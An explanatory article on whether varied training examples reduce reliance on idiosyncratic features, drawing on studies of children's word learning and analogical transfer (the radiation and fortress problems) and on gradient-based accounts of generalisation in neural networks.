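# Does training on varied examples reduce reliance on idiosyncratic features of single examples?

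## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Learning from examples means taking something from some cases and using it on different ones, which psychologists call transfer. Every example also has irrelevant features, and a learner who has seen only one example often cannot tell which features those are. Researchers in psychology, and later in machine learning, have asked whether a person or computer model that has learned from several examples, each with different irrelevant features, relies less on the irrelevant features of any one of them.

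A child hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs by. The word might mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things, running things, Max himself or the front half of a dog. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses this case to show how little a single example narrows down a word's meaning. Max rules out some meanings, such as cats or terriers, because he is neither. But all the meanings listed above fit him, so studying him for longer won't help the child choose among them. She needs either another example that fits some of those meanings but not others, or an assumption she held before she saw Max.

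Children do hold such assumptions. In experiments that Xu and Tenenbaum review, three-year-olds took a new noun to name a whole object rather than a striking part of it, and two-year-olds extended new names to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. Machine-learning researchers call a learner's prior assumptions its inductive bias. A learner whose bias fits the lesson may need only one example.

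An idiosyncratic feature is a property of one training example that is irrelevant to what the learner is meant to learn, such as Max's spots, his running or the street he ran down. A shared feature is a property that all examples of the thing to be learned have and that the right answer depends on, such as whatever makes an animal a dog. A constant accident is an irrelevant property that happens to be the same in every training example. If every dog in the lesson is a Dalmatian, spots are a constant accident, and the learner can't distinguish them from what makes an animal a dog from the lesson alone.

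Researchers in other fields use different terms for much the same ideas. Psychologists who study analogy use "surface features" for the objects, setting and wording of a story, and "schema" for an abstract description of a kind of problem and its solution. In machine learning, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a spurious feature as one that predicts the right label in the training data but no longer does when the data change.

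Whether a feature is accidental depends on what the teacher wants the model to learn. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) describe photographs in which the shape of a bird and a blue background predict the label "bird" equally well. The same photographs could also be used to teach a model to recognise sky, and then the bird's shape would be the accidental feature.

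### Four things that "more data" can mean

Suppose a teacher worries that the child will take "dog" to mean Dalmatians. She could play the same clip of Max ten times. This repetition may help the child remember the word, but it adds no information about what the word means. She could show ten different Dalmatians, which increases the number of examples. She could show ten dogs of different breeds in different places and postures, which keeps the number at ten but increases the variety, meaning how much the examples differ in properties that should not matter. Or she could show one black poodle. That single example rules out the Dalmatian meaning because the poodle differs from Max in breed, which ten Dalmatians of assorted sizes would not.

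*Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (2022) gives a toy example in which the variety of the training data changes while the number of examples stays fixed. Three cats and three lions are chosen for training from a set of twelve examples. In the full set, one property of the animals and one property of the setting each happen to correlate with the label. Choosing at random preserves both correlations. Choosing for variety in the animals' properties weakens the first, and choosing for variety in all properties weakens both, so a model trained on those six examples gains less from relying on either. The example is a count on toy data and doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in a real network.

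Studies of people also suggest that it matters which property varies. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* reports that varying a pattern's phase (roughly, where its light and dark bands fall) during training on a visual task helped people carry their skill to a new part of the visual field, while varying its contrast did not. As the paper notes, the sample was small and the range of variation was narrow.

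The wider literature often conflates these things. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed work from many fields and found a common pattern in which variable input makes learning harder at first and more general later. But "variability" covered at least four different manipulations. Cosmos' *The variation advantage*, a magazine account of the review, lists them as the number of examples, the differences between them, the diversity of the situations in which they occur, and their scheduling. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022), the review included over 150 studies, and none had compared the four directly.

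### An ideal learner that discards what does not recur

The differences can be counted for a simple ideal learner that works by elimination, an idea that Xu and Tenenbaum trace to Francis Bacon and John Stuart Mill. *Lecture 02* (Juba and Everett, 2015) gives a textbook version for rules that consist of a list of required features. The learner starts with an impossible rule that requires every feature and its opposite. It uses the first positive example to delete one of each pair, which leaves a complete description of that example. It then deletes whatever each later positive example lacks. It never deletes a feature that belongs to the right rule, because every positive example has that feature.

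Suppose the first example has 1,000 incidental features, and each recurs in any new example with probability 1/2, independently across examples. After *n* examples, the expected number left in the rule is 1,000 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. If the examples resemble one another more closely, so that each feature recurs with probability 0.9, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works for any number of features and any probability.

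| Examples seen | Varied examples (recurrence 1/2) | Similar examples (recurrence 0.9) | Copies of the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 31 | 590 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 1 | 349 | 1,000 |

If the examples are similar, the learner needs 67 of them, rather than eleven, to reduce the expected number of accidents in the rule to one. More examples can therefore make up for limited variety, but not for a complete lack of it. A constant accident recurs with probability 1, so it stays in the rule however many examples the learner sees.

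The averages do not require the features to be independent, but real features tend to occur together, so the result depends heavily on which examples are included. Dalmatians, for instance, share spots, short hair and a certain build. Adding one poodle to a set of Dalmatians removes all three features, while adding a hundred more Dalmatians may remove none.

Juba and Everett also prove that, given enough examples, the eliminating learner will with high probability be wrong on only a small share of new cases from the same source as the training examples. An accidental feature shared by all the training examples does no harm there, since the new cases have it too, but it can cause errors when the source changes.

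Elimination gives every surviving rule equal weight, but people favour some surviving rules over others. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people numbers that fitted a hidden rule and asked which other numbers below 100 would fit. Given only 16, they rated most candidates about equally likely. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, although "even numbers" fits those four just as well. Tenenbaum proposes that people assume the examples were drawn at random from the concept, so examples that all fit a smaller concept are unlikely to have come from a larger one. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two (leaving out 1). Each example that fits both rules therefore favours powers of two by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour it by about 4,800 to 1. A model using this principle accounted for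 91% of the variation in people's ratings, against 74% for a version that only checked whether each rule was consistent with the examples.

If a learner treats examples as random draws from a category, each additional example with the same incidental feature strengthens the mistaken belief that the feature matters. People who see three Dalmatians and hear the name "fep" do tend to restrict the name to Dalmatians, which is correct only if "fep" means Dalmatian rather than dog. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that people narrowed the name this way only when they saw the examples all at once. Showing six examples instead of three did not change this. Random-draw reasoning therefore explains the narrowing at most in part, and being able to compare examples side by side also plays some role.

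### How models learn from examples

A neural network is a computer model whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent, the usual way to set them, repeatedly finds the small change to the parameters that would most reduce the model's average error on the training examples, and makes that change. This gradually adjusts how much weight each feature carries, whereas the eliminating learner removes features entirely.

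Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained on a large, general body of data. The model already has tendencies from that earlier training, so a handful of new examples may affect it very differently than they would affect an untrained network.

In-context learning happens when a user puts examples or facts in the prompt, the text a language model receives, and the model uses them in its answer. The model's parameters do not change, so the examples or facts have no effect once the prompt is gone.

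Out-of-distribution testing means testing a model on cases that differ from its training examples in some way that may affect the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows why it is needed. The researchers trained networks to tell stars from moons on 4,000 images. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain network, in which every pixel has its own separate connections, reached 100% accuracy in training. It had learned position, so when the researchers let stars and moons appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about what guessing would give.

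Training on 4,000 images did not prevent reliance on a coincidence, and 4,000 more of the same kind would not have prevented it either. Teney and colleagues point out that even with infinite training data, a model can achieve the best possible accuracy while relying entirely on a coincidence, provided that the test data contain it too. They argue that a different kind of information helps, such as examples from several environments or pairs of examples that differ in a chosen respect.

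### What a fair test needs

When a group trained on varied examples does better on new cases than a group trained on uniform ones, one has to check that both had the same number of examples or training steps before crediting variety. Gorman describes how much this can matter in a dissertation on varied practice. In a classic 1968 experiment, Posner and Keele taught people to sort dot patterns into categories. Those who trained on heavily distorted patterns later did better on new distorted patterns than those who trained on mild distortions. But each person trained until they reached a set level of accuracy, so people with the harder patterns tended to get more practice. In 2024, Hu and Nosofsky gave both training groups the same number of trials, and the group with mild distortions did better. The two experiments also used different base patterns (recognisable shapes such as a triangle in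 1968, random dots in 2024), so the amount of practice may not explain the whole reversal.

Fixing the total number of training trials does not isolate the effect of variety, because the number of distinct examples can still change. In a study of rock classification that Gorman also describes, people learned each category from either nine different rocks or three, with the same total number of trials, and the nine-rock group did better on new rocks. This is good evidence that more distinct examples with fewer repetitions of each help people classify new rocks, but it doesn't show whether nine rocks that looked alike would have worked as well. A cleaner design holds the number of distinct examples and their repetitions constant and changes only how much the examples differ from one another.

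The order in which examples are shown also has to stay fixed. In another experiment that Gorman reviews, Sakamoto and colleagues taught people two categories of lines that varied equally in length, showing one category in order of length and the other in random order. People were then more likely to assign a line whose length fell between the two categories to the one they had seen in random order.

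For machines, the design of the model also matters. Trained on the same star and moon images, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, scored 100% both in training and when the positions were randomised. A study that varied both the examples and the network could not show which one caused the result.

Finally, the test must include cases in which the accidental feature and the right rule give different answers. In an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, the two agree, so a model that relies on position can't be distinguished from one that relies on shape. One way to separate them is to randomise the accidental feature. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label, and then made four test sets, each with a different picture left informative. Networks trained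 in the ordinary way did well when that picture was a handwritten digit, but did no better than chance with the other three.

A test is even more informative when the accidental feature and the right rule always give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label an elephant. If the experimenters had put every star where the moons used to be and vice versa, a network that relied only on position would have scored 0%, one that relied on shape 100%, and one that had learned nothing about 50%. With random positions, the network that relies on position and the one that has learned nothing both score about 50%.

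One can measure reliance on an accidental feature as the drop in score from a test where the feature agrees with the right rule to a test where it does not. If variety reduces reliance, the drop should be smaller after varied training than after the same amount of uniform training. Studies need to report the scores as well as the drop, because a learner that guessed at random on both tests would show no drop.

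## People who study one story and people who compare two

Psychologists have long studied transfer with Karl Duncker's radiation problem. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. People rarely think of this convergence solution. Gick and Holyoak (1980) report in *Analogical Problem Solving* that only two of the 42 people Duncker tested did so, and both needed prompting.

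Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution in a different setting. A general wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that a small group can pass safely and a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time. The soldiers, roads and mines are surface features of the story, and the shared feature is the plan to split a force and bring its parts together at the target.

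In an experiment with 143 undergraduates, 47 read the fortress story and then tried the radiation problem, knowing that the story might contain a hint. Of these, 76% gave a full or partial convergence solution, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. Another group read a version in which the general splits his troops in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country has to see. In that group, 49% found the solution. People therefore made some use of the similarity between the general's problem and the radiation problem, as well as the similarity between their solutions.

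A single story could also lead people to a solution that did not fit the problem. In a smaller experiment with ten people per group, one version of the story had the general dig a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten people who read it suggested operating to expose the tumour or putting a tube through the stomach wall, although the problem rules out surgery, compared with 43% in the other groups. The original story, about the attack on the fortress, also narrowed the range of ideas people considered. In the larger experiment, 28% of people who had read no story suggested some way of protecting the healthy tissue, compared with only 2% of those who had read the original.

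### Knowing the answer and not using it

The people in these experiments knew that the story was supposed to help. To find out what happens when people aren't told this, Gick and Holyoak had 27 people memorise the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then gave them the radiation problem. They told twelve people that one of the stories might help, and eleven of them solved it. Only three of the fifteen who got no hint solved it, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories.

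Most people who got no hint did not notice that the fortress story was relevant. Neither forgetting nor an inability to apply the story can explain the gap, because the two groups remembered it about equally well (recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 points) and nearly everyone who got the hint applied it. When the researchers left out the two unrelated stories, 43% of 37 people solved the problem before the hint (including two who solved it before reading the story), and 76% had solved it by the end. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people did significantly better with a hint.

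Gick and Holyoak's participants failed for a different reason than the network that told stars from moons by their position. The network had learned the wrong feature, whereas the participants had learned a plan that would work but did not think of the story about a general when they were asked about a tumour.

### What a second story adds

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak first tried to get people to extract the general plan from one story. They asked people to summarize the story, or added a statement of the underlying principle or a diagram, but none of these helped much.

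They then gave people two stories. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe the design in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*. Participants read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having firefighters circle it and all throw buckets of water at once. They summarised both stories, wrote down how they were similar, and went straight on to the radiation problem. Other participants did the same with one convergence story and one unrelated story. Those with two convergence stories did better on the problem, both before and after a hint.

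The researchers also graded what people had written about the similarities. A good description included the key parts of the solution: the forces are small, converge on the target, and arrive together. People who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve the radiation problem, with or without a hint. Gick and Holyoak concluded that people had formed a schema while working out how the stories were alike.

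But everyone who read two convergence stories had also compared them, so the benefit could have come from either the second story or the comparison. Catrambone and Holyoak separated these explanations with 77 students in four groups. Every student read two stories, so the groups did the same amount of reading.

| What the students did | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Compared two convergence stories | 47% | 68% |
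| Read two convergence stories without comparing them | 16% | 74% |
| Compared one convergence story with an unrelated one | 16% | 53% |
| Read one convergence story and an unrelated one without comparing them | 25% | 30% |

Without the comparison, a second convergence story did not improve unaided transfer, but it did help once people had the hint. Across both kinds of instruction, 71% of people with two convergence stories eventually solved the problem, compared with 41% of those with one. Having two examples seems to have made the plan easier to apply, and comparing them made people more likely to notice that it applied.

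Each group had only 19 or 20 students, so the main result (47% against 16%) is a difference between nine people and three. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

The students who compared the stories also spent more effort on them, which could have helped on its own. Students who compared a convergence story with an unrelated one also made an effort, but gained nothing before the hint. But looking for similarities between unrelated stories is a different task, and Catrambone and Holyoak did not think they had ruled out effort as an explanation.

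The link between the quality of people's descriptions and their success was weaker in this experiment. Among the 19 students who compared two convergence stories, seven of the twelve who mentioned at least one key part of the solution solved the problem unaided, compared with two of the other seven. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. Even a reliable link would not prove that the schema caused the success, since people who are good at describing a solution may also be good at finding one.

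### How comparison could remove the details

According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, researchers broadly agree on how people match two cases. People line up similar relations and pair the objects that play the same role in them, a process called structural alignment. Applied to the stories of the general and the fire chief, this process could produce a schema in five steps.

1. The reader represents each story as a set of relations, such as who is trying to overcome what, and by what means.
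2. The reader lines up the relations that match. This pairs the general with the fire chief, the soldiers with the water, and the fortress with the fire. Soldiers and water have little in common as objects, but in each story they are the force that acts on the target.
3. The reader keeps the relations that both stories contain. In each, many small forces reach a target from several directions at once.
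4. The reader drops the details that have no counterpart, such as the mines and the buckets.
5. The reader stores what is left as a description of a kind of problem and its solution.

The eliminating learner that Juba and Everett describe also deletes from its rule any feature that a later example lacks, but it automatically checks each new example against that rule. A person can read and remember two stories without checking one against the other, which would explain why the students who did not compare them gained so little before the hint.

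Eliminating the features that differ between stories also leaves in place any irrelevant features they happen to share. Catrambone and Holyoak found signs of this when they asked people simply how the stories were similar. People listed many things that have no bearing on the solution, such as a hero who saves the day.

The reader also has to decide how abstract the comparison should be. Gick and Holyoak (1980) point out that the fortress story and the radiation problem don't match in every detail. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves destroy healthy tissue. The mismatch disappears if one describes both cases more generally, as situations in which the full force can't be sent along one path. But a description can also be too abstract to be useful. One participant took from the story only that the general had found some new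 information, and could suggest only that the doctor might find some too.

*Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who compared two examples of negotiations were better at retrieving similar cases they already had in memory. This held for events from their own lives and for cases the researchers had supplied. The finding suggests that comparison does more than create a schema for later use, since such a schema would not help with older memories.

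People had stored those older cases before they made the comparison, so the comparison must have changed what they searched their memory for, not how they first took the cases in. Gentner and colleagues still give schemas a role in this. They argue that a schema formed at the time of recall can guide the search, and their simulations use one model for both directions. On this account, a person can use an old memory without removing irrelevant details such as the soldiers and mines, as long as they search for a plan rather than for soldiers.

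### When a single example comes to mind

People sometimes apply a single example to a new problem without any comparison or hint. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and tried a problem about a broken lightbulb. A laser could repair the filament, but a beam strong enough to do so would shatter the glass around it. With no hint, 81% suggested aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with one of ten students whose textbooks left out the radiation problem.

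That rate is very high for a single example seen several days earlier. The researchers attribute it to a laser resembling an X-ray far more than an army does, and to a filament inside fragile glass closely matching the structure of a tumour inside healthy tissue. To test this, they turned the lightbulb problem into a story with a solution and gave it to 63 students before the radiation problem, with different groups reading different versions.

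Two versions replaced the laser with an ultrasound machine. This is a surface change, since the solution works the same way with either. In two versions the glass was no longer at risk, and the problem was that no single machine was powerful enough. This is a structural change, because it alters the reason for using several machines and makes it matter less that they point from different directions.

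| Version of the story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Changing the laser to ultrasound cut solutions before the hint by about half but made almost no difference after it. Changing the reason for using several machines reduced solutions both before and after the hint. An irrelevant resemblance therefore affected whether people thought of the story, but had little effect on whether they could use it. Holyoak and Koh call these results preliminary because they come from one set of stories and one surface change. They also mention an experiment in which a seemingly minor surface difference made six-year-olds less able to use an analogy even when told to, so surface features can still matter after the learner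 has the right example in mind.

To explain the pattern, Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem partly activates every memory that shares it. A memory comes to mind when its total activation passes some threshold. X-rays activate memories of lasers, and the sealed target activates memories of other sealed targets, so both features activate the lightbulb story. The fortress story gets little activation from surface features, so most of its activation has to come from its structure.

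This mechanism does not by itself explain why comparing two stories helps. Removing the soldiers from a stored story does not give it more features in common with a problem about a tumour. To help, comparison would have to either strengthen people's memory of the shared relations or make them pay more attention to the same relations in the new problem. The experiments by Gentner and colleagues support the second possibility but don't rule out the first.

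Researchers also disagree about how much surface features dominate retrieval. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) treats surface similarity as more important than structure, whereas Holyoak and Koh found that the two had effects of about the same size. The MAC/FAC computer model first picks candidates from memory with a quick matcher that ignores structure. This matcher can easily miss a case with a similar structure but a very different setting, so the model never examines that case's structure. The model does allow some purely structural remindings, since people occasionally have them.

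Goldwater (2021) describes a conflict between this laboratory evidence and the history of science. People in experiments seldom think of a distant case that works on the same principle, yet scientists have drawn many useful analogies between distant fields. Expertise may explain part of this conflict. Holyoak and Koh cite research showing that experts in physics represent problems by their underlying structure, while beginners go by surface features. The historical record also preserves only the analogies that scientists noticed, so nobody can count the useful ones they missed.

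How an example is presented can matter too. Pedone (2001) used diagrams of converging arrows in place of a story. People seldom used a static diagram, and adding diagrams of the steps in between did not help. Adding a statement of the convergence principle did help, and animating the arrows to move towards the target helped a great deal. When the arrows pointed outwards, neither static nor animated diagrams worked. People can therefore notice the relation that matters without comparing examples, if a single example makes it obvious.

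### Delays, new settings and better questions

In the early experiments with two stories, participants got the radiation problem right after the comparison, in the same session, so they may have guessed that the tasks were related. Holyoak and Koh point out that this can't explain why two convergence stories worked better than one, because both groups had the same reason to guess. But these experiments don't show whether the advantage would hold in ordinary life, where the problem doesn't come right after the lesson.

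Catrambone and Holyoak tested this with 97 students, all of whom read two convergence stories. Some compared the stories, and the rest summarised them a second time to make the two groups' workloads more similar. Everyone then spent half an hour on a questionnaire that they thought was for a different study. Some tried the radiation problem immediately afterwards, and others tried it a week later in a different room.

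The advantage of comparing the stories disappeared. Between 6% and 11% of each group solved the problem before a hint, about the rate expected of people who had read no story. After the hint, the total rose to 65% of those tested the same day and 42% of those tested a week later, so many still remembered the plan. Students who had written good descriptions did no better than the others before the hint, although they did better after it (78% against 48%). Since unaided performance was almost as poor after half an hour as after a week, Catrambone and Holyoak attribute it more to the change of setting than to the passage of time.

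In the next experiment, with 65 students, they changed the wording of the radiation problem so that it mentioned rays reaching the tumour "all at once". This phrase referred to the simultaneous attack in the stories without mentioning the stories. Among students who had compared the stories, six of the fifteen with good descriptions now solved the problem before a hint, compared with one of the eighteen with poor ones. Comparison still gave no reliable advantage overall. People seem to have been able to use what they had learned only when the wording of the new problem referred to the relevant part of it.

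Catrambone and Holyoak then tried to improve the comparison. They asked one group of students about the goals, obstacles and methods in the two stories. They asked another group more detailed questions, including why it was important that the soldiers, or the water, all arrived at the same time. Of the students given the detailed questions, 86% mentioned small forces or surrounding the target before they saw any model answers, compared with 26% of those given the simpler ones. The students given the detailed questions also worked on a third convergence problem, about an aquarium.

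Of the students who got the detailed questions and the extra problem, 36% solved the radiation problem before getting a hint, compared with 10% of the others. Those who also got the reworded version had the highest rate, 53%. In a control group of sixteen people who had read no stories, no one solved it.

Only about one in ten of the students with the simpler questions used the solution unprompted. This is surprising, because they too had studied model answers containing all the key parts of the solution and had written them out from memory. Being able to state the schema was evidently not enough, which fits the earlier finding that adding a statement of the principle to one story did little to help.

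The last experiment tested 23 students a week after they had studied three convergence cases with detailed questions. Before receiving a hint, 64% of those who had read all three cases as stories solved the radiation problem, as did 83% of those who had worked out the third case themselves. The difference was not reliable. Across both groups, 74% solved the problem before a hint. In the two earlier experiments, only 7% and 23% of the students who compared two stories without much guidance did so after a week.

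This shows that people can apply a solution to a very different problem a week later in a new setting. It doesn't show how much the third case and the better questions each contributed to the improvement, because the researchers introduced them together. A separate unpublished experiment found that the aquarium story on its own led to no more unaided solutions than one of the original stories, so it was not simply a better example.

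Most of these experiments varied how many stories people read, or whether they compared them, but not how much the stories differed from one another. The delayed experiment with 97 students is an exception. Some read two military stories, some read two about fires, and some read one of each. Catrambone and Holyoak found that the combination of stories made no difference to transfer. If people keep whatever two stories have in common, those who read two military stories should have kept the irrelevant military setting as well, and found it harder to apply the plan to a tumour. Before the hint, so few people solved the problem that a difference would have been hard to detect. But they also found no difference after the hint, when one would have been easier to detect.

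## How gradient descent treats shared and idiosyncratic features

For each example, gradient descent computes the small change to the parameters that would most reduce the error on that example alone, without comparing it with other examples. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, point out that at this stage "everything looks relevant for a dataset of size 1". The examples affect one another only when gradient descent averages the changes into a single update, so any preference for shared features has to come from how these changes combine.

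Researchers call the change that one example calls for its gradient (strictly, the gradient points the opposite way). It is a list with one number per parameter, which together define a direction. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, describes what averaging does with just two examples, *a* and *b*. Suppose the network could reduce its error on *a* in two equally good ways, by adjusting either of two separate sets of parameters, and the same is true of *b*. One of the two ways is common to both examples. The sum of their gradients is then

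*g* = *g*ₐ + 2*g*ₐᵦ + *g*ᵦ

where *g*ₐᵦ is the change that helps both, and the other two terms each help only one. The common change counts twice. If a hundred examples had a change in common, it would count a hundred times, while each private change would still count once.

Chatterjee argues that this is why networks often do well on new examples. Removing one training example barely affects a gradient direction that a hundred examples share, but it can eliminate a direction that comes only from that example. A model trained mostly through updates in widely shared directions therefore depends little on any one example, and such models tend to do about as well on new examples as on their training examples.

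### A linear model, worked through

The effect can be calculated exactly in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

There are *n* training examples, and the right answer for each is 1. Each example has a shared feature of size *s* and a private feature of size *r* that no other example has. All weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the average of half the squared error.

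1. Call the weight on the shared feature *u* and the weight on each private feature *v*. The private weights stay equal to one another because the examples are alike in every other way. The model's prediction for each training example is *su* + *rv*, and its error is *e* = 1 − *su* − *rv*.
2. Every example pushes the shared weight up by an amount proportional to *se*, so the average push is also *se*.
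3. Only one example pushes on any given private weight. Its push is *re*, which averaging over all *n* examples reduces to *re*/*n*.
4. Since the weights start at zero and the two pushes keep the same ratio, *u* and *v* stay in the ratio *s* to *r*/*n*. They can be written as *u* = *ks* and *v* = *kr*/*n*, where *k* grows during training.
5. Training ends when the error reaches zero, which happens when *k*(*s*² + *r*²/*n*) = 1.
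6. A new example has the shared feature and a private feature that the model has never seen, whose weight is still zero. The prediction comes from the shared feature alone and equals *su* = *ns*²/(*ns*² + *r*²).

The table gives this prediction for *s* = 1 and *r* = 3, so the private feature is three times as prominent as the shared one. A perfect prediction would be 1. The last column adds the same accidental feature, also of size 3, to every training example but not to the new one.

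| Training examples | Prediction for a new example | With a constant accident in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 1 example repeated 100 times | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Repeating one example a hundred times doesn't reduce reliance on its idiosyncratic feature, because every copy reinforces that feature's weight as much as the shared feature's weight.

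When gradient descent trains the model on a hundred different examples, the model relies much less on each private feature but doesn't stop using it. Each private feature contributes 0.08 to the prediction for its own training example, down from 0.90 when there was only one example.

The number of examples needed depends on how prominent the shared feature is. The prediction for a new example reaches one half when *n* = (*r*/*s*)², which is nine examples here. If the shared feature were ten times fainter, it would take 900.

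The constant accident is a different problem, because every example increases its weight too. As *n* grows, the prediction for a new example without the accident approaches 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10 but never exceeds it. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because after a hundred examples the model predicts 0.99 for a new example that has the accident. If the accident is reversed (−3 instead of 3), the model predicts −0.79.

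Suppose some of the hundred training examples lack the accident. If one does, the prediction for a new example rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and if ten do, it rises to 0.55. Those ten examples alone would have given 0.53, so the other ninety add almost nothing. This model needs quite a few such exceptions, whereas the eliminating learner would need only one.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, work through a similar model with four training examples and equal-sized features. The average gradient on the shared weight is four times as large as on any private weight, and the formula above gives 0.8 for a new example. Without the shared feature, the model still fits all four training examples, but only by memorising each one, and what it learns doesn't help it predict a fifth.

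### Suppressing what few examples support

Nobody can list the shared and private features of a real network in advance, so Chatterjee tested the idea indirectly, by giving some training images the wrong labels. A handwritten 3 labelled "7" has little in common with real sevens, so a network can fit it only by using peculiarities of that image. He trained networks on 60,000 images of digits, shuffling none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the labels. Every network eventually reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but the networks learned correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones, and they learned more slowly overall when more labels were shuffled. We would expect both results if gradients add up across correctly labelled images but not across mislabelled ones.

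Chatterjee then changed the training method. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples, here 100 at a time. For each parameter, he clipped the most extreme gradients in the batch, up to eight at each end, so that a few examples could not have a large effect on it. The more he clipped, the more slowly accuracy on the training images pulled ahead of accuracy on new ones. When he clipped at least two at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of images with correct labels, so the networks had largely stopped memorising the wrong labels. With heavy clipping, however, accuracy on both training and new images eventually fell.

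Clipping is too slow for large networks, so Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, replaced it with a median and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. For each parameter, they used the middle value of the gradients from the last three batches. This keeps a gradient that appears in all three batches but removes one that appears in a single batch. For example, if the three values are 0, 0 and 6, their average is 2 but their median is 0.

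When half the labels were shuffled, networks trained in the ordinary way learned both the correct and the shuffled labels, while networks trained with the median of the gradients from three batches learned the correct labels but not most of the shuffled ones. Averaging the gradients from the same three batches gave almost the same result as ordinary training, so the difference came from taking the median and not from combining batches. This is good evidence that networks need weakly supported gradient directions to memorise wrong labels.

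The evidence that suppressing these directions improves accuracy on new images is weaker. Chatterjee and Zielinski later repeated the test with half of the training images replaced by random noise. Training with the median reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 77 percentage points to 26. But ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on the training set, which implies about 23% on the test set, while training with the median stayed below 50%, which implies at most 24%. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from not memorising the noise. On ImageNet without added noise, the median reduced the gap only from 47 points to 43. Either most of that gap has another cause, or the median of three large batches removes only the most weakly supported directions.

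The median also made it harder to learn many ordinary photographs. Zielinski and colleagues trained eight networks from different random starting points, stopped each at 50% training accuracy, and counted how many had learned each photograph by then. With the median, training accuracy later reached 99% on the photographs that all eight networks had learned early, but only 61% on the third of the collection that none had.

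How hard an image is to learn seems to depend on what it has in common with the other training images. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a network on one image at a time, it needed about as many steps for hard images as for easy ones. The network learned easy images faster only when it trained on many of them together.

The two researchers also measured how often a training step that reduces the error on one image reduces it on others. In a sample of 50,000 real photographs, a step that reduced the error on one photograph typically did the same for tens of others. With images made of random pixels, it did so for only one or two. But in a different network, AlexNet, the figure for random images reached about 40 at one point in training. In AlexNet's first layer, the random images still had almost nothing in common, so the memorising probably happened there while the later layers treated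 all the images alike. A measurement averaged over a whole network can miss this. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* quotes an earlier paper in which Chatterjee and Zielinski call the link between aligned gradients and success on new cases "complicated".

These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they don't test variety directly. None kept the number of examples fixed while changing only how much the correctly labelled examples differed from one another.

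### Patchwork solutions

Parascandolo and colleagues object that averaging can also preserve a collection of unrelated tricks. They give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows showing the right moves and the other with the solutions written in by hand. A student can solve every puzzle in both books by learning to follow arrows and read handwriting, without learning any chess, but could not then solve the puzzles in a third book with no markings.

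Neither trick works in both books, so neither is a shared feature. But averaging the two books' gradients keeps a change that helps with only one book, as long as the other book's gradient doesn't oppose it. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR. Training stops once the error is low enough, so if the tricks are easier to learn than chess, there may be little error left that learning chess would reduce.

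Their proposed fix, the AND-mask, divides the training data into environments, such as the two books, and calculates a gradient for each. For each parameter, it counts how many environments' gradients would increase the value and how many would decrease it. If the difference is too small a share of the total, there is too little agreement, and the AND-mask leaves the parameter unchanged for that step. Otherwise, it applies the usual average update.

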